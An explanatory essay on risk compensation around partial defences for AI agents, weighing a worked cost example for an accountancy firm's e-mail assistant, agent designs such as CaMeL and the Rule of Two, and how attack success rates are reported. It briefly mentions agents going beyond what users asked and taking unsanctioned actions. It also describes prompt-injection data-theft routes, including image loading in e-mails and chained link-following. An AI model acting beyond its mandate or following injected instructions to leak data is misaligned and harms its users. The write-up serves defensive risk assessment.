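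Other kinds of behaviour can look the same from outside. Suppose the assistant leaks a customer's file a month after the company installs a guardrail. The company may have relaxed because a leak would hurt the customer and not the company. This is moral hazard, taking more risk because somebody else bears the loss, and the company may have known exactly how weak the guardrail was. Or an employee may have stopped reading the assistant's drafts because the last 200 had been fine. This is overtrust in automation, which can develop without any guardrail. Or the manager may have thought the guardrail scanned attachments when it only read the text of messages. This is ignorance of what the product does, and the company may not have changed its behaviour at all. Accurate figures about the guardrail would help with ignorance but do little about moral hazard.

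### How much extra risk cancels a defence?

Suppose attackers target an AI agent ten times a year, 20% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the owner $1,000. The expected loss is

10 × 20% × $1,000 = $2,000 a year.

A guardrail then cuts the success rate to 2%, which would bring the loss down to $200. But the owner feels safer, gives the agent five times as many risky tasks and lets it use four times as much money. If attacks grow in line with the tasks, and damage in line with the money, the expected loss becomes

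50 × 2% × $4,000 = $4,000 a year,

which is twice what it was without the guardrail. Attacks succeed a tenth as often, but the owner's exposure has grown twentyfold. The owner would have broken even at tenfold growth. If exposure had only tripled, the loss would have been $600, and the owner would have kept most of the benefit.

The owner acts on how effective the defence seems, which can differ from the actual effectiveness that determines the break-even point. If the vendor had claimed an attack success rate of 0.2%, the owner would have expected to lose $400 a year after the expansion and might have thought it well worth it, even though the real loss would still have been $4,000.

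### Seat belts and racing cars

Economists have argued about risk compensation since the 1970s, mostly in connection with cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and several other safety features in the mid to late 1960s. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many people would have died without the new rules. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) reported evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

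Peltzman recalled in a much later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, finding that car safety rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed didn't change. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) described the result as a shift in who died, with more deaths outside cars offsetting the lives saved inside them. On that reading, drivers' sense of safety harmed pedestrians, much as a company's confidence in a guardrail might harm its customers.

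The finding has not held up well. In the same interview, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work", but maintained that critics dispute the size of the response, not the basic theory. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting but concluded that the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for the theory.

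Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis with 22 more years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. If wearing seat belts made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, because belts don't protect them. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths inside vehicles. Deaths outside vehicles didn't detectably change in the main estimates, but they rose in some versions of the analysis that gave populous states more weight, so a small increase in risk-taking remains possible.

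Other economists are less willing to dismiss the theory. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests of car-safety policies had found some offsetting, though those tests used aggregate figures. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that, on average, safety changes left the number of driver casualties the same because drivers became more reckless.

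Racing drivers win by using extra safety to drive faster, while a reckless commuter saves a few minutes at most. A company competing to automate its work may be more like the racing driver.

### Helmets and face masks

Cyclists show little sign of risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen didn't support the idea that helmets make people take more risks, three had mixed results, and two, both from one laboratory, supported it. One of those two was *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), in which Gamble and Walker gave participants either a helmet or a baseball cap and told them it was there to hold an eye tracker. The helmet wearers took more risks in a laboratory task, though a helmet couldn't have protected them from anything in it.

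Most of the 23 studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't. This has the same weakness as comparing computers with and without antivirus, since careful people may be more likely to use protection. Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one of these, cyclists accustomed to helmets rode more slowly without one. Esmaeilikia and colleagues don't count this as support, because it shows the effect of taking protection off, not of putting it on. That seems a little strict, since the same people rode faster with a helmet than without. But cyclists who weren't accustomed to helmets rode at about the same speed either way, and they are the better comparison for a company installing its first guardrail.

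Face masks provide clearer evidence that feeling protected changes what people do. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on the streets of Paris with more than 4,500 interactions. A researcher, sometimes masked, asked a pedestrian for directions from one metre away, then stood still while a colleague noted how close the pedestrian came. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the researcher wore a mask. Those who thought the risk of infection was low because of the mask came between 4 and 15 centimetres closer. In a virtual-reality version, the mask had no clear effect on how close people came if it didn't change their estimate of the risk.

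Aranguren and colleagues then ran their own break-even test. They assumed a poor mask that only halves the risk of infection and leads a person to stand 15 centimetres closer. Even then, the mask reduced the risk more than the shorter distance increased it.

Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks could create a "false sense of security" and lead people to neglect hand-washing. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), a *BMJ* article, looked at six randomised trials and found that mask wearers washed their hands no less than other people. It argued that the idea of risk compensation seemed a greater threat than the behaviour itself, because the idea delayed useful measures. The Paris experiment suggests that the article was wrong to dismiss the behaviour altogether, but right that it matters little in practice for masks.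 Someone who rejects a useful AI guardrail because it will make people complacent could be making the same mistake as the opponents of masks.

These results are less reassuring about software, though. There is a limit to how close a pedestrian can come or how fast a commuter can drive, but the owner of an AI agent can multiply its exposure a hundredfold in an afternoon by connecting it to the company's main database. Drivers also risk their own lives and notice near misses, whereas an agent's owner may not see attacks at all, whether they fail or succeed.

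### Did antivirus make anyone careless?

Pearman, Munson and colleagues (2016) tested whether home computer users take more risks when they feel protected, in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*. They monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 249 people, including 114 of those they monitored. If antivirus made people feel safe enough to neglect other precautions, its users might be slower to install security updates.

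Monitored users with antivirus were more likely to have Windows updates switched off completely, and survey respondents with antivirus were more likely to delay or decline updates. Both differences fit the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected, but neither was statistically significant, so they are too weak to rely on. People with antivirus were also more likely to say they had had a virus in the past, and this difference was significant (p = .001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in a thousand samples).

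These people may well have been infected before they installed antivirus, so we can't conclude that antivirus made them careless. Somebody who has lost a week's work to a virus has a good reason to install it. People with a scanner may also report more infections because it detects ones they would otherwise miss. Pearman and colleagues listed the effect of past viruses as a question for later research.

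One user wrote, "I like to poke around on the Internet", and wanted something to clean up the results. That sounds like risk compensation, though the person may have poked around just as much before having protection. Another worked online, had to visit websites they didn't fully trust, and felt this made antivirus necessary. This person seems to have chosen the protection to suit the risk, as one would hope. Pearman and colleagues considered their evidence preliminary and wanted larger samples.

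### What programmers let AI agents do

Coding agents are a good place to look for risk compensation in the use of AI because they often ask for permission before they act. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to edit files and run commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions.

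These people say they take more risks when they feel protected. Much of this risk-taking sounds reasonable. An agent that can only reach a disposable copy of the files can't do much damage, so approving its requests without much thought adds little risk. Relying on a filter that misses some dangerous commands is riskier.

A third of the respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is closer to overtrust or fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. According to the paper, users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Users who accept it for this reason are tired of the prompts rather than falsely confident.

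Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they still pay attention to it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which newcomers approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

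### Does automatic review pass the break-even test?

Approval prompts are a partial defence, and a poor one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may do better. Still, a company that relies on human approval as its last layer of defence may be much less protected than it thinks.

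Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through, and the classifier let 116 through. A user as inattentive as the testers would therefore have to face nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before being worse off.

People do give the agent more to do in auto mode. Among business customers, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). One user, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and said that only auto mode made this possible. If dangerous commands grew by 25% too, and did the same damage as before, the expected loss would be

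1.25 × 116 ÷ 910 = 16%

of what it was with manual approval. The true growth in exposure could be larger, since an agent that runs all night may try far more commands for each finished change, and nobody is awake to interrupt it. But it would have to be very much larger to cancel the benefit.

By contrast, a careful person who reads every prompt and lets through only 5% of dangerous commands would more than double their risk by switching to auto mode, even without giving the agent any extra work. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully. The classifier at the time missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

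Anthropic also compared real sessions, which should reflect any change in users' behaviour as well as the quality of the classifier. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, Anthropic's safety system had already flagged all of these sessions for review. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

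### People who wrote their own rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether giving users more control keeps them careful. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

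One group decided on every action as it came up. Another first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. A third group had a model that approved some actions and referred the rest. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three.

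Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, so they relaxed. Yan's results can't confirm this, because the groups also differed in how many prompts they saw and when they made their decisions. The participants' ratings are slight evidence against it, because all three groups felt about equally in control, and under risk compensation we would expect the rule writers to feel safer. Still, the rule writers stopped fewer unrequested actions than the other groups while feeling just as much in control, so their confidence didn't match their protection. No real money or data was at stake, and people might read more carefully if it were.

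### When a company relaxes

In a company, the person who feels protected may not be the one who takes the risk or the one harmed by it. For example, a security manager might install a guardrail, a product manager might hear that the assistant is now protected and connect it to payments, and a customer might lose money. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen. The security manager may know the guardrail's limits but never hear that the assistant has been connected to payments.

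One decision can also change many people's exposure at once. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. That may well be safer than relying on each of them to read every prompt, but if the company has overestimated the classifier, its mistake affects every employee.

False confidence is also harder to observe in a company than in an individual. The company may grant permissions it would have refused a year earlier, or keep postponing the fix for a known flaw. The card industry's old choice between a code review and a web application firewall made such delays easy to justify. None of the AI studies described here followed companies before and after they installed a guardrail, so they can't show how often a guardrail leads companies to grant wider permissions or postpone fixes.

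None of these studies gave everyone the same agent and told only some people that it was protected. A vendor could run that experiment quite easily by switching on a new guardrail for all its customers, announcing it at first to a randomly chosen half, and comparing what the two halves allowed their agents to do over the next few months. Both halves would have the same protection, so any difference in permissions would come from knowing about the guardrail.

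## How should an AI deployer decide what a partial defence is worth?

A company that installs a guardrail first, and only then decides what its AI agent may do, will have the guardrail's success rate in mind when it grants permissions. To avoid being swayed by it, the company can make its decisions in this order:

1. Assume that an attack succeeds, and list the worst things the attacker could do.
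2. Reduce that damage with limits that hold whatever the model decides.
3. Only then count how much less often attacks succeed because of the filter.
4. If the remaining risk is intolerable, don't deploy the system.

These steps condense David C's advice in the NCSC's article on prompt injection. A ten-person accountancy firm, for example, might apply them to an AI assistant that reads incoming e-mail, searches the firm's files and sends replies.

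### Assume the attack works

An attacker who takes over a model can use its tools. David C therefore equates the possible impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A deployer can assess that harm without having to imagine what a clever injection might look like.

The criminal could search for every client's tax records and e-mail them to an outside address. They could write to clients from the firm's real address and announce new bank details. They could also tell the firm's own staff something false, such as that a filing deadline had moved. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) has a similar list for an e-mail and calendar assistant, which includes deleting important messages or moving them where the user won't look. This firm's assistant can't delete or move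 anything, so the firm can leave those out.

Suppose that the theft of all the tax records would cost $2 million and close the firm.

### Give the model a stranger's privileges

The second step requires what David C calls deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary software that give the same result every time and don't depend on a model's judgement. The article recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a safeguard that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The firm wouldn't let a stranger search its client files, so its assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading a stranger's e-mail.

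The assistant's login can't enforce this, because the assistant uses the firm's own account, which can open every file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The firm needs software that looks up the sender of each e-mail, opens only that client's folder, and sends the reply only to the address the firm has on record, so a criminal who forges a client's address never sees the answer. Each e-mail also needs a fresh session, because otherwise a stranger's injected text could still be in the prompt when the assistant opens the next client's folder.

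An employee who asks which clients still owe documents, however, wants the assistant to search everything, including e-mails from strangers. For these questions the firm can let the assistant read all the files but give it no way to send anything out.

That removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out). Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers showed that this combination allows data theft, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But people who combine tools from different suppliers can create the trifecta themselves, and no single vendor can then fix it for them.

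The trifecta covers only stolen data. An assistant that never touches a private file can still do harm if a stranger's e-mail can make it cancel an order. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this too. It says that until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
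- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. Without A, the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it has no sensitive data to leak, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it includes "change things", which the trifecta had left out.

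When the accountancy firm's assistant answers staff, it has access to private tax files (B) but doesn't communicate externally (C), so it follows Meta's rule. When it replies to clients, it has all three properties. Read literally, the rule would then require a person to approve every reply. The NCSC's version is less strict in this case because clients are entitled to see their own tax files. That exception is safe only if the firm has matched each client to the correct folder and address.

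Human approval is also a weak substitute for a limit, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed. Even an attentive reader can be fooled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could make the AI hide stolen data in a draft using invisible characters.

### A diagram that said "safe"

Meta's original diagram of its rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), had three overlapping circles, with the overlap of any two labelled "Safe" and the centre labelled "Danger". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. One of Meta's authors replied that B was meant to cover access to every sensitive system, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter. But the author agreed that "safe" was the wrong word, and Meta changed it to "lower risk".

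The correction matters because readers are more likely to remember a diagram than its caveats. A developer who saw the first version could reasonably have concluded that an agent with two properties needed no further protection. The author explained that the rule was meant as a minimum. Meta also warns in the article that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, for instance when a user blindly approves a warning.

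### Make the plan before opening the mail

Limits on files and recipients restrict what an agent can reach. A designer can also restrict how much influence untrusted text has on the agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply it to different degrees:

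| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
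| Dual model | The model with tools never sees untrusted text. A second model, without tools, reads it | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the untrusted text arrives | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

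The best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, published in 2025. Suppose an accountant tells the assistant to answer Mrs Harris's latest e-mail. A model that has seen only this instruction might write:

```
email = read_latest(from = "Harris")
topic = reader("What is the sender asking for?", email)
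files = search(topic, folder = "Harris")
draft = reader("Answer the question from these files", email, files)
send(draft, to = "harris@example.com")
```

Here `reader` is a second model that can process text but can't use tools. If the e-mail contains an injection, `reader` may follow it and return a nonsensical topic or a misleading draft, but it can't change the folder or the address, because the program fixed both before the e-mail was opened. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from as it moves through the program, so that a rule can stop data from going to somebody who shouldn't have it. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore puts CaMeL among the defences that check an agent's actions against a policy, rather than those that try to recognise malicious text.

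The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not the content of its messages. If the program had searched all the firm's files instead of one folder, an injection from Mrs Harris's account could have leaked another client's records through the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in their e-mail assistant. The design works much better when combined with the NCSC's rule about privileges.

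A deployer should consider how much the defence reduces the agent's usefulness. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injections planted in them. An unprotected agent completed 63.5% of the tasks when there were no attacks, and attacks on it succeeded 30.7% of the time. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks (under 32%).

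That figure probably overstates the loss of usefulness for a company deploying an agent today. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and weak models do badly at writing a whole program in advance. The researchers were also promoting a rival design, AgentSys, which let through 0.78% of attacks and completed 64.4% of tasks in their test. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an e-mail assistant in most uses, since strangers' e-mails should rarely determine what it does next. The loss will be larger for a firm that wants its assistant to read a message, work out what needs doing and do it.

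### What the filter adds

The firm can now estimate what a filter is worth. Suppose attackers send the firm five injected e-mails a year, of which 20% work without a filter and 2% work with one. Suppose also that the limits confine the damage to one client, and that every successful attack does the maximum damage, which costs $20,000.

| Defence | Largest loss from one attack | Expected loss per year | Expected loss per year if attackers learn to beat the filter |
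|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Filter only | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Limits only | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Limits and filter | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The same filter saves $1.8 million a year in a firm with no limits and $18,000 a year in a firm that has them. A salesperson could honestly quote the first figure, but a firm that has already set its limits should pay no more than $18,000 a year for the filter.

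The firm could add the two defences in either order and get the same total if all the numbers were equally reliable, but the 2% is less reliable than the $20,000. The 2% comes from a test, and may be far too low for an attacker who adapts. The $20,000 depends on which folder the software opens, and rewording an e-mail doesn't change that. An e-mail that gets past the filter is therefore unlikely to get past the limits too, though it might get past a second filter. The limits also make the firm less attractive to attack, because a thief who can get only one client's file may no longer break even.

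The limits also cost money, because employees have to handle any message that involves two clients. Suppose the assistant saves $60,000 of staff time a year without limits and $45,000 with them. On average, the firm then loses $140,000 a year with only a filter, gains $25,000 with only the limits, and gains $43,000 with both, less the price of the filter.

If the worst loss were $100,000 instead of $2 million, the filter alone would gain the firm $50,000, and the firm would do better without strict limits as long as the filter kept working as tested. So strict limits like CaMeL's aren't always worth having, for example when a shop's assistant can leak only its opening hours.

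### Limits can have holes

A limit protects a system only if its designers have thought of every way round it. In May 2026, according to Willison, researchers found a way round one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails could load images from other websites. When the user opened an email, the request for an image could send data to those sites. The accountancy firm's assistant could leak data in the same way through its answers to staff, unless the firm blocks those answers from loading external content.

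Anthropic had a similar problem with the tool that Claude uses to read web pages. The tool refused to open addresses that Claude had made up, which should have stopped attackers from getting Claude to send them stolen data in an address. But it did open links found on pages it had already visited. The researcher Ayush Paul used a series of these links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

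Holes like these can give a firm false confidence in a limit, just as a good test score can give it false confidence in a filter. The firm's $20,000 figure is correct only if the assistant has no other way to send data. Still, Anthropic closed this hole by changing a rule, and no rewording of the attack would reopen it. A firm that blocks one malicious e-mail learns much less about whether it will block the next one.

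David C also advises logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so repeated failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. In the accountancy firm, a blocked request for another client's folder should trigger an alert, because the assistant would not need that folder to do its job.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

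Many people want an agent because it can read whatever arrives and act on it. Without access to files or the ability to send messages, it may save them little work. Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses don't fit the Rule of Two, such as background processes, where waiting for a person to approve each step would be disruptive or ineffective.

One answer is to change an agent's limits as the task requires. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. This change must be one-way, or instructions the agent read online could later make it send the private data out.

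Another option is to build narrower agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and ask instead what kinds of agent can do useful work while resisting prompt injection. For the accountancy firm, that might mean using one assistant to answer clients and another to help staff, each with only the access it needs.

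OpenAI has made its strictest limits optional. Its Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model or making an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and that people at higher risk would find the loss of features worthwhile. Willison approved of it, but noted that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Users who never look for the setting may assume they already have that protection.

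Anthropic has argued that a good enough filter can do much of what limits do, at least for programmers. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode in 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following plausible instructions to install a malicious package. The true success rate could also be higher than some companies could accept. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in 720 attempts about one time in 18. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 72 scenarios are too few to confidently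 rule out a rate of 4%.

Removing its limits would save the accountancy firm $15,000 a year in staff time, but each successful attack would cost $1.98 million more. With five attacks a year, removing them would be worthwhile only if the filter let through fewer than one attack in 660, or about 0.15%, and kept doing so as attackers adapted. Even then, the firm would be accepting a small chance every year of having to close.

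### When to say no

The fourth step considers the worst possible loss rather than the average. A women's refuge might want the same assistant, but its files contain residents' addresses. Opening one folder at a time would limit a leak to one resident, but that leak could get her killed. A filter would make a leak less likely but no less serious. The refuge could let the assistant handle donations without giving it access to residents' files.

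David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". The NCSC and its international partners have since given similar advice on agents. Their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NCSC New Zealand (2026) published in May, sets out how organisations should assess the risks of agents. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants organisations to begin with clearly defined pilots and consider whether a lower-risk tool would do the job. It considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the agency issued interim advice to use sandboxes (closed-off environments), human oversight and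 tightly controlled access.

### When the harm is in the answer

The second step does much less for a public chatbot that can explain how to make a chemical weapon. The attacker is the user and the harm comes from the answer itself, so closing folders, blocking recipients or removing tools would not stop the chatbot from giving the recipe. Almost all the protection has to come from the model's training and from filters. If the filter misses twice as many attacks, the expected harm roughly doubles, whereas the same deterioration at the accountancy firm with limits would cost another $2,000 a year.

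A developer can still limit who gets the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the general release, had safeguards. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas such as cybersecurity, went only to vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. This works for specialists the developer can vet, but a product for the general public has to accept unvetted users.

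A developer whose filters aren't good enough for public release may have to delay the model. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it described as "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

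The essay separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. That delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The release pause is the better example of a company refusing to rely on a partial defence that it considers too weak. Outsiders can't easily check the decision to pause, because they would need to know the standard and how far the classifiers fell short of it.

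A deployer can combine filters with other defences. A risk report from Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its real-time classifiers. If monitoring catches a jailbreak within a day, fewer people can use it. But monitoring can't take back an answer someone has already read, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment.

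The worst outcome also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If so, that use of the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. The same argument wouldn't apply to a jailbreak that unlocked something no other public model could do, so a developer with a more capable model needs a better filter before releasing it.

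## How should the strength of a partial defence be reported?

A firm that wants to know how many attacks a filter lets through usually has to rely on a number from the company that sells the filter. Even if the number is correct, the firm may learn very little from it, because the number depends on the test as well as the filter.

### One model, two honest descriptions

AI developers publish a system card for each major model, describing how they tested it. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports two tests of how well the model resists prompt injection when it writes code. The security company Gray Swan ran both.

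For the first test, Gray Swan took attacks that people had submitted in public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on many different models. An attacker who made 15 attempts with these attacks on a coding task had a 0.3% chance of succeeding.

For the second, Gray Swan used Shade, a program that learns to attack. Shade trained on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 on each of the same tasks. It succeeded at least once on 31 of the 40.

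A salesperson could therefore truthfully say that Fable 5.1 holds out against a persistent attacker more than 99% of the time, and a critic could just as truthfully say that a program broke it on three quarters of the tasks and that 200 automated attempts can take only a few hours.

Even the second test can be summarised accurately in two ways. Anthropic repeated it after switching on its prompt injection probes, a kind of guardrail that inspects what the model reads. The defence then stopped 98% of Shade's attempts, but Shade still got through on 18 of the 40 tasks.

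### What a buyer needs to know

A useful report of a test would state:

- who attacked: the vendor's staff, an outside company, volunteers or a program
- what the attackers knew. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside a model, those who see its answers and the scores behind them, and those who see only the answers
- how long they had, how many attempts they made and what it cost
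- whether the attacks were static or adaptive and, if adaptive, whether the attackers adapted them to this defence or an older one
- what counted as a success. The standard test of StruQ, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, is whether an attacker can make the model print a set phrase such as "HACKED!", which is a long way from making it send money
- how often attackers succeeded within one, ten and a hundred tries
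- the result for the worst scenario as well as the average
- how often the defence blocked harmless work
- the date, and the exact version of the model, the defence and the test.

An average failure rate can hide large differences between settings. On the competition attacks, Fable 5.1's overall failure rate after 15 tries was 1.0%, but it was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Someone who runs an agent that works this way and reads only the average would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

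The published Shade figures are consistent with an even wider range of success rates on the task where the defence did worst. With the probes on, 2.05% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, which is 164 successes spread over 18 tasks. If Shade did about equally well on each of those tasks, its success rate on the worst one was about 5%. If it succeeded once on each of 17 tasks and 147 times on the last, the worst rate was over 70%.

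Versions matter because the tests change as well as the models. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model and number of tries. The increase probably came from Gray Swan's update to the benchmark rather than from any weakening of Opus 5, since the later figure covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic also disclosed that some results in earlier cards were wrongly labelled "without thinking", when Gray Swan had tested the models with thinking switched on.

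It isn't always clear which model a success rate applies to, either. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that passes risky-looking cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. During the Shade test without probes, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Shade succeeded on 9.77% of those, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. So the 9.26% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. Anthropic was right to report it, since customers' risky-looking requests would be rerouted too, but without the breakdown a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Fable 5.1.

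### One, ten and a hundred tries

A vendor needs to report how often attacks succeed over repeated tries, rather than leave buyers to work it out. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries, and 63% within a hundred.

If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% in ten tries and 99% in a hundred. Gray Swan measured about that rate for ten tries, but a far lower one for a hundred. All hundred tries failed more than a third of the time, presumably because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Looking only at the 4.7% would have made a buyer far too optimistic about Opus 4.5, and using it to calculate the rate for a hundred tries would have made them too pessimistic.

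Anthropic's figures for one, ten and 15 tries against Fable 5.1 come from a fixed collection of attacks, so they don't apply to an adaptive attacker.

### What zero successes prove

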